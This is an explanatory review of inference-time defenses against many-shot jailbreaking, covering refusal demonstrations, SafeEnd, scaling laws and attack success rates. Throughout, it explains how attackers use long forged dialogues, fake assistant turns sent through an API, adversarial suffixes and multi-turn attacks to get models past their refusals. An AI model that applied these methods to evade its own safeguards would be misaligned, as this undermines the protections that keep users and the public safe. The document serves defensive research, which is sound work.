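# Inference-Time Defenses Against Harmful In-Context Demonstrations

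## What are harmful in-context demonstrations, and where can a defense act?

A harmful in-context demonstration is an example, placed in a language model's prompt, of an AI assistant complying with a request it should refuse. A single example rarely has much effect, but dozens or hundreds in a row can lead a model to answer a dangerous question that it would refuse if the question came alone. Inference-time defenses try to prevent this without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They add text to the prompt, check it, or rewrite it before the model processes it.

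### Learning from examples, and training to refuse

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task or behavior from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) introduces it with a prompt that lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word. The model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate. Each example, a request together with a response, is called a demonstration or "shot". In-context learning also helps with summarization, arithmetic, and tasks that users invent on the spot. Researchers are still working out how it happens inside the network.

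A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests during training. After pretraining the model on a very large amount of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by rewarding better answers over worse ones (reinforcement learning). Both steps change the model's weights, and both can include harmful requests that the model should refuse.

The model's weights favor refusal, but a prompt full of harmful demonstrations favors one more compliant answer, and each added demonstration strengthens that pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked this inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They put between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. With one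 demonstration, the activations were among those typical of harmful prompts. They moved progressively closer to those of harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and were among them with 16. The plot of these activations reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it is better evidence that something shifts steadily with each added demonstration than of what exactly shifts.

Learning from examples may also only partly explain why these attacks work. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran attacks of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and found that length mattered most. Even repeated examples or random filler text could get past a model's refusals. If that's right, a defense that counteracts what the model learns from harmful examples would still leave it vulnerable to long prompts.

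### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In 2023, researchers studied jailbreaks that used a handful of harmful demonstrations. Prompts can now hold many more demonstrations because models accept longer inputs. At the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million.

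In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper behind that announcement, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with the extra space. The attacker writes a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then adds the target query, the request the attacker wants answered. On Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model of 2023, the attack failed with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. The attack also worked on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 demonstrations were enough for every model in the study. A separate group within the team reimplemented the attack and tested it on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where it succeeded more often than the other jailbreaks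 in that benchmark.

Before publishing, Anthropic warned other developers and added some protections to its own systems. The figures describe models from 2023.

The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of target queries that get a harmful answer. With thousands of answers to read, the judge of what counts as harmful is nearly always another language model. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labeled examples and had it sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses. It agreed with human labels about 98% of the time on a test set of 2,000. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe text. Ackerman and Panickssery asked two general-purpose models whether each answer was appropriate. These criteria differ, so an evasive answer that neither refuses nor helps could pass one judge and fail another,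 and ASRs from different papers are not strictly comparable. When a defense reduces the ASR to one or two percent, the remaining rate is about as large as the error of a judge that is right 98% of the time.

### The power law

ASR has another drawback. It can sit at zero for a long stretch while the attack is quietly gaining ground. Anil and colleagues therefore also used negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular response. A response with probability 1 has an NLL of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. A lower NLL for a harmful response means the attack is closer to working. Averaged over many target queries, the NLL followed a simple curve:

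NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the height of the curve, and so how unlikely the harmful response is to begin with (at n = 1 the NLL is C + K). The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as n grows. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds more demonstrations.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, log NLL = log C − α·log n. The literature therefore calls C the intercept (strictly, the intercept is log C) and α the slope.

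Suppose, with made-up numbers, that K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 8, and that the harmful response is a single word, so that the probabilities are easy to read. With 4 demonstrations, the NLL is 8/√4 = 4, a probability of about 2%. With 16 it is 2, or about 14%, and with 64 it is 1, or about 37%. If extra safety training doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 64 demonstrations instead of 16 to reach an NLL of 2.

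Rearranging the formula gives (C/NLL)^(1/α) as the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given NLL, so doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α). This factor is 4 when α = 0.5 (as here), 16 when α = 0.25, and 2 when α = 1.

The choice of 0.5 has some theoretical support. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues analyze a toy model in which one component of the network averages information across all n demonstrations. If the demonstrations are identical, the distance from the limiting behavior shrinks like 1/n, so α = 1. If they vary, each adds its own noise to the average, and the distance shrinks like 1/√n, so α = 0.5. Real models may not match either value, and Anil and colleagues leave testing this mechanism to later work.

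It did find that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, which makes defense harder in two ways. The attacker needs fewer demonstrations, and by the rule above, any given increase in C delays the attack less.

The NLL of an answer is summed over all its tokens, so a long answer can have a very large NLL even if the model complies freely in different words. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations of insults, while the NLL of the specific insults in the researchers' dataset was still around 100. The trend in NLL is therefore more informative than its level, and ASR remains the measure of whether people got harmful answers. Computing NLL also requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for some commercial models.

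For defenses, the broad shape of the curve matters more than the exact formula. The formula breaks down at n = 0, where n^(−α) is infinite. Anil and colleagues offer a version that stays finite there, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is one more fitted constant. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models and found that most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant.

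### Why fine-tuning delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tested whether more training would stop the attack. They first measured how ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the curve. C increased, so harmful answers became less likely at the start, but α did not decrease. They then trained directly against the attack by fine-tuning a model on prompts with up to ten demonstrations, each prompt followed by a harmless response. When they tested this model with up to 30 demonstrations, C had again increased and α had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on attack prompts of the same length gave the same result, and K did not change significantly in any of these experiments.

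In the worked example, raising C while leaving α unchanged multiplies the number of demonstrations the attacker needs, but a longer prompt can supply them. Anthropic wrote that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak. According to the paper, a long enough delay might be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts. But combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower C, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed. At α = 0.5, halving C cuts that number to a quarter. A lasting fix would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

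A side result is relevant to defenses that add good examples to the prompt. After enough supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations of harmless behavior no longer made the model more likely to answer harmlessly, because it had already learned to do so.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. It treats the model as if it were weighing hypotheses about what task the prompt sets. Each hypothesis has a starting probability (a prior), and every demonstration shifts the odds by a constant factor. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behavior, but enough demonstrations still overcame it. Under this formula, a lower prior adds a fixed number to the demonstrations an attacker needs, while a higher C in the power law multiplies that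 number, but the total stays finite in both cases.

Later evidence is more hopeful. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples and found that the slope flattened, often to zero, and that jailbreaks at up to 48 demonstrations almost disappeared. They think their training worked where the 2024 training had not because it included attacks with fake speaker labels, which exposed the model to more varied versions of the pattern. But they tested only one small model, with a context window of 8,192 tokens. On one of their datasets, they projected that jailbreaks would start again at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times their model's window but a small fraction of the windows some models already had in 2024.

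Capping prompt length would work because it limits n, which keeps the NLL from falling below C·n^(−α) + K at the largest n allowed. Anthropic called this the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but preferred to look for another defense because a cap would also stop users from giving a model long inputs, such as a book or a large body of code. A defense that blocks learning from examples would also interfere with legitimate uses, since Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia and commonsense reasoning. Anthropic reported more success with methods that classify or modify the prompt before the model processes it.

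### Who writes which part of the prompt

A chat model receives its whole input as one stream of text, which special markers divide into roles. The system role usually holds standing instructions from the application's developer, the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. As Ackerman and Panickssery describe it, a model learns in training that system text carries authority, that user text comes from outside and may contain anything, and that assistant text shows proper behavior. A forged assistant reply therefore looks like an example of proper behavior, because it appears to be a record of what this assistant does.

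In an ordinary chat application, the developer writes the system text, puts the user's words between user markers and sends the result to the model. The attacker controls only the text between those markers. They can still write a dialogue with made-up speaker labels, but the software marks it all as one user turn.

Users have more control over the conversation history when they call the model directly through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the caller normally sends the full conversation with each request, and that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. A caller can therefore invent a history in which every harmful reply carries a genuine assistant marker. According to Anil and colleagues, the plain version of many-shot jailbreaking needed this kind of access because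 consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a false history. Providers can't simply remove the feature because it also has legitimate uses, such as giving the model examples. Anthropic's API reference notes that some Claude models return an error if the request ends partway through an assistant reply. This prevents a caller from writing the opening words of the answer, but not from inventing earlier turns.

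Studies disagree on how much the genuine role markers matter. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and the slope hardly changed. Ackerman and Panickssery found that imitation labels considerably weakened the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, and suspected that such a small model had trouble understanding them. This disagreement matters for any defense that removes role markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its marker.

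These facts determine the threat model, which lists what each side can do. Chen and colleagues describe a typical one, in which the attacker cannot see or alter the model's weights or other internals. The attacker can only write in the conversation, but can adapt as it goes on. The defender may change the input before the model processes it, and must keep the model useful for everyone else.

Who can defend a model depends on who is attacking it. If the attacker is a user of an application, the developer can put a defense in the wrapper. An attacker who calls the API controls the wrapper and will leave the defense out, so only the company that runs the model can stop them.

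### Four places to act

The attacker's text can be written as D q, where D is the run of harmful demonstrations and q is the target query. A defender can add text before it, after it, or in both places. In-Context Defense (ICD) adds refusal demonstrations R at the start, so the model reads R D q. Each one shows an assistant turning down a harmful request. SafeEnd, from Chen and colleagues, adds one fixed refusal demonstration S at the end, giving D q S. Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD) uses written warnings instead of demonstrations and places one before D q and another after it.

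All of these defenses leave the harmful demonstrations in place and depend on the model giving enough weight to the added text. That text has to flatten the power law's slope or raise its floor. If it only raises C, an attack needs more demonstrations but can still succeed, as was the case with the fine-tuning of 2024.

The third place a defense can act is on the input, before the main model reads it. A separate classifier scores D q for harm, and the system can refuse based on that score. A longer D doesn't help the attacker against the classifier the way it does against the main model. It may make the attack easier to detect, since Anil and colleagues point out that defenders can monitor for the repeated dialogue steps of the standard attack.

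The last option is input sanitization, which removes or alters parts of D q, such as speaker markers, before passing it on. Some threat models rule this out. For example, Chen and colleagues assume the defender cannot filter or edit the attacker's text after the fact and can only add to it.

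## Can examples of refusal placed before the user's message cancel harmful examples?

Refusal examples at the start of a prompt usually weaken harmful demonstrations without cancelling them. In tests on Vicuna, Claude 2.0 and Llama 3.1, most attacks that worked without In-Context Defense still worked with it. The defense has sometimes worked much better against jailbreaks that contain no demonstrations, and a simple calculation of how the examples' effects add up explains part of this difference.

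### How the defense works

Wei, Wang and Li (2026) present both ICD and the attack it mirrors in the journal version of a paper first posted in October 2023. They reason that if examples of compliance make a model more compliant, examples of refusal should make it refuse more.

The defender collects a few harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal, either written by hand or recorded from a model that already refuses. The defender then places these pairs before the user's message. In one pair from a later experiment, the user asks how to hack into someone's account, and the assistant replies that it can't help because hacking is illegal and violates the owner's privacy. The defender uses the same pairs for every user and message, regardless of the attack.

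### Attacks that contain no demonstrations

The best early result came from a test with adversarial suffixes. These are strings of characters, often gibberish and found by automated search, that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Wei and colleagues took suffixes found on other models and tried them on Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023. The suffixes succeeded 21% of the time against the undefended model, and never when the prompt began with one or two examples of refusal. The test was fairly easy, though, because Llama 2 already resisted most of the suffixes and nobody had tuned them to get past ICD.

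More recent results are mixed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined three refusal demonstrations with a written safety instruction. They ran six known jailbreaks, including role-play personas and requests disguised as poems, and had a classifier judge whether each response was safe. One version of the instruction described a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant"), and the other described the task of giving safe answers and refusing harmful requests.

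With the role instruction, adding refusals made three of the four ordinary models safer. Qwen-7B-Chat, for example, went from 94.6% safe responses to 99.1%. With the task instruction, the same refusals made three of the four less safe, and Qwen-7B-Chat fell from 96.5% to 82.9%. For a fifth model, Qwen3-8B set to reason at length before answering, safe responses fell from 90.8% to 77.6% with the role instruction and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the task instruction.

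Wang and colleagues conclude that examples reinforce a role but distract from a task, though their evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. Their average gain of 2.2 points for role instructions excludes the reasoning model, while their average loss of 8.7 points for task instructions includes it. Across all five models, refusals lowered the role instruction's results by an average of 0.9 points. Their explanation also relies on the idea that longer prompts draw attention away from the instruction, which should affect a role instruction of similar length just as much.

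Another of their results raises doubts about whether the refusals caused the improvement. On Pangu-Embedded-7B, a model from Huawei, adding three harmless question-and-answer pairs (one about the capital of France) to the role instruction improved its result by 4.3 points, compared with 3.9 points for refusals. Their experiments didn't include refusals without a safety instruction, so they only show how ICD performs when added to one. Even so, a developer who adds refusals to an existing safety prompt can't assume they won't do harm.

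### Refusals against harmful demonstrations

Wei and colleagues also added example refusals to prompts containing ten harmful demonstrations, using Vicuna, another open model from 2023. One refusal lowered the attack success rate from 87% to 59%, and two lowered it only slightly further, to 56%.

Anil and colleagues tested the defense on Claude 2.0 with much longer prompts. They collected the model's refusals to 20 harmful questions that were not in the test, checked them by hand, and put the same 20 question-refusal pairs before every attack. The attacks contained 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations and targeted 256 questions from several categories of harm. For questions about deception, the only category with a published figure, the ASR at 205 demonstrations fell from 61% to 54%.

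A drop of seven points is small for a test of this size. If the 256 questions were split evenly among the four categories, the deception category had 64, and seven points is four or five answers. The reduction was minor at every attack length they tried, including short attacks in which refusals outnumbered harmful demonstrations by 20 to 8, though short attacks also succeed less often, which leaves less to reduce. They considered adding more refusals as attacks grow longer, but judged it impractical to adjust the defense to the size of each attack.

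In 2026, Chen and colleagues retested ICD with ten refusals to compare it with SafeEnd. They ran four attacks on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Across these eight combinations, ICD lowered the average ASR from 76.7% to about 66.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to about 38.6% on Qwen2.5 7B. The table below gives the results for many-shot jailbreaking alone, alongside those of the two earlier studies.

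| Study and model | Refusals | Harmful demonstrations | ASR without ICD | ASR with ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Vicuna | 1 | 10 | 87% | 59% |
| Wei and colleagues, Vicuna | 2 | 10 | 87% | 56% |
| Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0, deception | 20 | 205 | 61% | 54% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 10 | 32 | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 10 | 32 | 74.8% | 65.0% |
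| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 10 | 32 | 39.5% | 34.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o, HarmBench | 10 | 32 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench | 10 | 32 | 10.5% | 9.8% |

Chen and colleagues label their main results as a test with 32 harmful demonstrations, but that number may be wrong. The main results give Qwen's undefended ASR as 39.5%. In their separate experiment on attack length, it was 22.0% at 32 demonstrations and reached 39.5% only at 256. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the attack had little success even without the defense, and a change of half a point is too small to interpret.

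Their retest also gives some reason to doubt that refusals work by offsetting harmful examples. Many-shot jailbreaking and a refinement of it called PANDAS depend on such examples, while the other two attacks, Crescendo and X-teaming, steer a conversation toward the harmful request over several turns. Yet on Llama 3.1 8B, ICD stopped between 12% and 15% of the successful attacks in all eight combinations. If refusals mainly cancelled harmful examples, their effect should have depended more on whether the attack used any.

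### The mixture theorem

The theory behind ICD treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one that complies with harmful requests and a safe one that refuses them. The harmful source starts with weight λ, which safety training makes small, and the safe source starts with weight 1 − λ. As in Arora and colleagues' formula, each demonstration is evidence that shifts the odds between the two sources.

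Δ measures how strongly a demonstration indicates which source it came from. A harmful demonstration is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the harmful source as from the safe one, and a refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe source. If Δ = 0.5, this factor is about 1.65.

Two further assumptions simplify the mathematics. First, both sources are equally likely to contain any given request, so only the responses are evidence for one source over the other. Second, how each source responds to a request does not depend on anything before that request, so demonstrations can change the weights of the two sources but not how either source responds.

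Wei and colleagues then ask how many demonstrations are enough to bring the model's behavior within a small distance ε of one source alone. For harmful demonstrations, the number is

k = (1/Δ)·[ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 2]

and for refusals it is

k = (1/Δ)·[ln(1/(1−λ)) + ln(1/ε) + ln 2]

The bounds differ only in their first term. With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, the bracket for harmful demonstrations is 6.91 + 2.30 + 0.69 = 9.90, and dividing by 0.5 gives a bound of about 20. For refusals, the first term is only 0.001, so the bracket is about 3.00 and the bound is about 6.

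A refusal carries the same evidence, Δ, as a harmful demonstration, even though it may appear to be worth more than three of them. The apparent difference comes entirely from the starting point, since a model with λ = 0.001 already gives the safe source a weight of 99.9%. By direct calculation, the model is within ε of that source with no refusals, so the bound of 6 is sufficient but far higher than necessary at these values.

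A more serious limitation for this question is that the theorem doesn't cover prompts containing both harmful demonstrations and refusals, the kind a defender against many-shot jailbreaking faces. The harmful bound applies to prompts with only harmful demonstrations, and the refusal bound to prompts with only refusals.

### A simplified contest

The same assumptions lead to a simple formula for a prompt that contains both, if every demonstration carries exactly Δ of evidence. Let h be the number of harmful demonstrations and s the number of refusals. The odds of the harmful source begin at λ/(1−λ). Each harmful demonstration multiplies them by e^Δ and each refusal divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

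log-odds of the harmful source = ln(λ/(1−λ)) + Δ·(h − s)

A log-odds of zero means that the two sources are equally likely. Negative values favor the safe source and positive values the harmful one.

With λ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.5, the starting value is −6.91. Each harmful demonstration adds 0.5, so the attacker needs 14 demonstrations (6.91/0.5 = 13.8) to reach even odds. If the defender puts 20 refusals first, the starting value falls to −16.91, and the weight of the harmful source is less than one in twenty million. Each harmful demonstration still adds 0.5, so the attacker now needs 34 to reach even odds, which is one more for each refusal the defender added.

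The attacker has the advantage because the defender must choose s in advance, and a prompt that holds hundreds of demonstrations has plenty of room to outnumber a fixed set of refusals. In the test on Claude 2.0, the formula would treat 205 harmful demonstrations with 20 refusals as equivalent to 185 without any. The undefended attack would be nearly as strong at 185 as at 205, so the formula would predict a small drop in ASR.

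Refusals in this model therefore act like the fine-tuning of 2024, which moved the starting point and only delayed the attack.

Refusals and harmful demonstrations cancel one for one only if both are equally informative. If a refusal carried twice as much evidence as a harmful demonstration, 20 refusals would offset 40 harmful demonstrations, and the attacker would need 54 in total for even odds. More persuasive refusals increase the number of demonstrations the attacker needs, but that number is still finite.

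### Where the counting model fails

Converting the measured success rates to log-odds gives a rough check on whether every refusal counts equally. On Vicuna, the first refusal lowered the ASR from 87% (log-odds 1.90) to 59% (0.36), a drop of about 1.54 in log-odds. The second lowered it to 56% (0.24), a drop of 0.12. On Claude 2.0, all 20 refusals together lowered the log-odds by 0.29, an average of about 0.014 each.

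Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar. When Chen and colleagues placed their single SafeEnd demonstration at the start of the prompt, the many-shot ASR on HarmBench fell from 63.5% to 58.0%. ICD's ten refusals, also placed at the start, reduced it to 55.0%, three points lower than with the single demonstration. On AdvBench, one refusal reduced the rate from 74.8% to 69.0%, and ten reduced it to 65.0%.

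These conversions are crude. An ASR averages over many requests, some of which a model may always refuse or always answer, so it isn't the probability that an attack will succeed on any single request. The examples in the Llama comparison also differed in both content and number. Still, the returns diminish so quickly that the refusals don't seem to provide equal evidence. The first may provide most of the useful information, that this assistant refuses harmful requests, and later ones may just repeat it. That would fit Anil and colleagues' earlier finding that harmless demonstrations stopped helping a model that had already learned to respond harmlessly.

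Harmful demonstrations may have diminishing returns too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of log-odds formula to Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a particular persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

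The formula fitted well once Bigelow and colleagues let evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. N examples now add a constant times N raised to a power below one, instead of Δ·N. The probability barely moves at first, rises steeply around even odds, and then levels off. Predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. These experiments also altered the model's internal activations, and each test held out certain strengths of that alteration, so the correlation is weaker evidence about prompts longer than those they fitted.

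If evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, the number of harmful demonstrations needed to offset each refusal can change considerably. Suppose the evidence from each kind of example grows with the square root of its number, and that 14 harmful demonstrations still reach even odds when there are no refusals. With 20 refusals in the prompt, the attacker then needs √h = √14 + √20, which gives h of about 67, compared with 34 under linear growth. The attacker must add more demonstrations than the defender added refusals because each later demonstration contributes less evidence.

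That would help defenders, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't mix opposing examples in one prompt, so their results can't confirm it. And 67 demonstrations would fit easily in the prompts that Anil and colleagues used, so diminishing returns make the attack longer but still feasible.

### What is proved about protective prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that weighs protective text against hostile text. They also treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved source and an ill-behaved one. However, they measure text in sentences, and the protective text can be any passage typical of the well-behaved source, such as a set of refusals.

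Their first theorem concerns a model with no protective prompt. If the ill-behaved source has any positive weight λ and its text is distinguishable enough from the other source's text, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved source. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, so making bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds a fixed number of sentences.

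Their second theorem adds a protective prompt of L sentences at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of that prompt, a hostile prompt of the following length is enough to overcome it:

(1/β)·[ln(1/λ) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4] + (β′/β)·L + (σ/β)·√(L/δ) + 1

Here β is a lower bound on the average evidence from a hostile sentence, and β′ is an upper bound on the average evidence from a protective sentence. The constant σ limits how much the evidence varies. The middle term, (β′/β)·L, dominates for long protective prompts, and β′/β is the exchange rate between protective and hostile text. The simplified contest above assumed a rate of one.

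Wolf and colleagues estimated these constants on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 by comparing the ordinary model with a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They found β of about 20, β′ of about 30 and σ/β of about 0.35. With those values and δ = 0.1, a protective prompt of 20 sentences raises the sufficient length by roughly 36 sentences, 30 of them from the middle term.

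Wolf and colleagues' formula gives a length at which a hostile prompt is enough to overcome a protective one, but a shorter attack might also work. The formula therefore limits how much protection the defender can count on from a given prompt. It doesn't guarantee that an attack must be any particular length, although they write that the hostile prompt must grow in proportion to the protective one.

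It also depends on assumptions that may not hold for real models. The two kinds of text must remain distinguishable after any preceding text that ends with a badly behaved sentence, and hostile sentences must keep providing an average of at least β of evidence each. Wolf and colleagues note that their basic definition can be relaxed to let the evidence per sentence decline as the prompt gets longer, which is closer to what Bigelow and colleagues observed. The hostile prompt may also need to be longer than the model's context window allows.

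Their small experiment shows this effect. They used the disagreeable copy to write hostile sentences and fed these to the ordinary Llama 2 chat model, whose answers turned disagreeable after about three sentences. A default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment tested a personality trait, not help with dangerous requests, and the fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for whatever ill-behaved source the real model might contain. Still, the short delay was in the direction the theorem suggests.

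A third theorem covers attacks spread over a conversation. If a user opens with a harmful request and the model refuses, the refusal stays in the model's context and counts as protective. The user then needs more hostile text in total than in a single prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker avoids this by also writing the assistant's side of the dialogue, so the context contains no genuine refusals. ICD adds some refusals back, but the attacker can include more harmful examples than ICD adds refusals.

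### The prediction about order

Chen and colleagues found that the effect of a refusal depended on its position in the prompt. The same refusal lowered Llama 3.1 8B's many-shot ASR on HarmBench by 5.5 points at the start of the prompt and by 59.3 points at the end, after the target query. The log-odds formula doesn't predict this difference because it counts how many examples of each kind the prompt contains and ignores where they are. Under the formula, 20 refusals should have the same effect before, among, or after the harmful demonstrations.

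## Does a refusal example work better at the end of the prompt?

A refusal example worked far better at the end of the prompt in Chen and colleagues' tests. A single refusal demonstration placed after the target query stopped more than nine in ten of the many-shot attacks that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues explain why this method, SafeEnd, works by comparing harmful demonstrations to a temporary round of fine-tuning that a refusal can reverse, but this doesn't explain why position matters. It is also unclear whether the defended model refuses the attacker's question or just stops answering it.

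### The drift behind the idea

Chen and colleagues based SafeEnd on the drift described earlier, in which a harmful request's activations moved toward those of harmless prompts as harmful demonstrations accumulated. To measure the drift, they first gave each model a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations and found the two directions in which the activations varied most. These directions largely separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The researchers then plotted the activation at the last token of each attack prompt along the same directions. Because they chose the directions without using the attack prompts, the drift doesn't result from fitting the plot to the attack.

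Chen and colleagues think the model stops refusing because its activations drift toward those of harmless requests. If so, an attack should succeed once the activations have crossed over, which on Llama happened by 16 demonstrations. But when Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) tested the same Llama model in *PANDAS*, 16 demonstrations produced harmful answers to only 16% of AdvBench requests, even with three tries at each. The two teams used different demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues' may have been stronger. Still, it seems that the model can refuse a request that falls among the harmless ones in the plot.

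### Harmful demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations changes the weights slightly for each one, in the direction that makes its harmful answer more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that putting the same demonstrations in a prompt shifts the model's activations in the same way. The weights stay fixed, and the effect ends with the prompt.

They build on a result from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) about the transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to a second layer, which multiplies it by weights. Dherin and colleagues proved that the block's output with a context can be reproduced without the context by slightly changing these weights.

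Single numbers show why. Suppose that when the model reads only the query, the attention layer passes on a 3, and a weight of 2 turns it into 6. With demonstrations in front of the query, the attention layer passes on a 4, and the output is 8. A weight of 8/3 would have turned the original 3 into the same 8, so the demonstrations have the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 8/3. For vectors and matrices, the equivalent change in the weights W is

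ΔW = (W·ΔA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where A(x) is what the attention layer passes on for the query x alone, and ΔA is how much the demonstrations change it.

This identity is exact, but it holds for any text before the query and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it isn't evidence that harmful demonstrations change the weights in the direction that training on them would. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to more parts of the network, but tests it on linear regression and leaves language models to later work.

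Chen and colleagues get the direction from another formula. They write the activation for x after N harmful demonstrations as

Z\*(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N)·Σ∇Lᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N)·Σ∇Z(x; θ)·∇Lᵢ

Here Z(x; θ) is the activation for the query under weights θ, and Lᵢ is the NLL of the harmful answer in demonstration i. The gradient ∇Lᵢ gives the direction in weight space that raises this NLL fastest, so subtracting it makes the harmful answer more likely. The step size is η, and ∇Z(x; θ) converts a change in weights into a change in activation. The ≈ sign marks a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to the step and is reasonable only for small steps.

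The equals sign in this formula is a definition, although Chen and colleagues write that they prove an equivalence with fine-tuning. They assume that reading the demonstrations amounts to taking a gradient step, which is the claim at issue, and then derive what such a step would do. In their limitations section, they call the theory an approximation.

The formula also fits poorly with the drift that motivated it. It averages the gradients by dividing by N, so sixteen similar demonstrations would shift the activation about as far as one, unless η grows with N. The paper's formula for real fine-tuning adds the gradients without dividing, so it doesn't have this problem.

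Other evidence suggests that in-context learning and fine-tuning differ. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that in-context learning preserved rich information about the input, whereas fine-tuning suppressed features irrelevant to the task. Fine-tuning may also be harder to undo. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) tested models fine-tuned on harmful data by starting their answers with words of refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot". The models struggled to finish without producing unsafe content. After a many-shot prompt, however, one complete refusal stopped nearly all harmful answers, even though it replied to a different question. Chen and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would involve fine-tuning a model on the attack's demonstrations and checking whether its activations shift the same way as when it reads them in a prompt.

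### One fixed refusal

SafeEnd adds the same demonstration to every prompt, after the user's text and just before the model generates its answer. In the demonstration, a user asks "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines."

The demonstration comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), where it was used for fine-tuning rather than in a prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues further trained models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning, using a single safety example. This restored the refusals regardless of how many harmful examples the earlier training had included. Chen and colleagues got the idea from this result that one refusal might be enough in a prompt.

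SafeEnd was tested against the same four attacks as ICD. Each table cell gives the ASR without the defense, then with it.

| Model and test set | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 63.5% → 4.2% | 68.0% → 4.5% | 77.0% → 0.0% | 60.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 74.8% → 4.5% | 96.0% → 4.9% | 86.2% → 0.0% | 88.0% → 0.0% |
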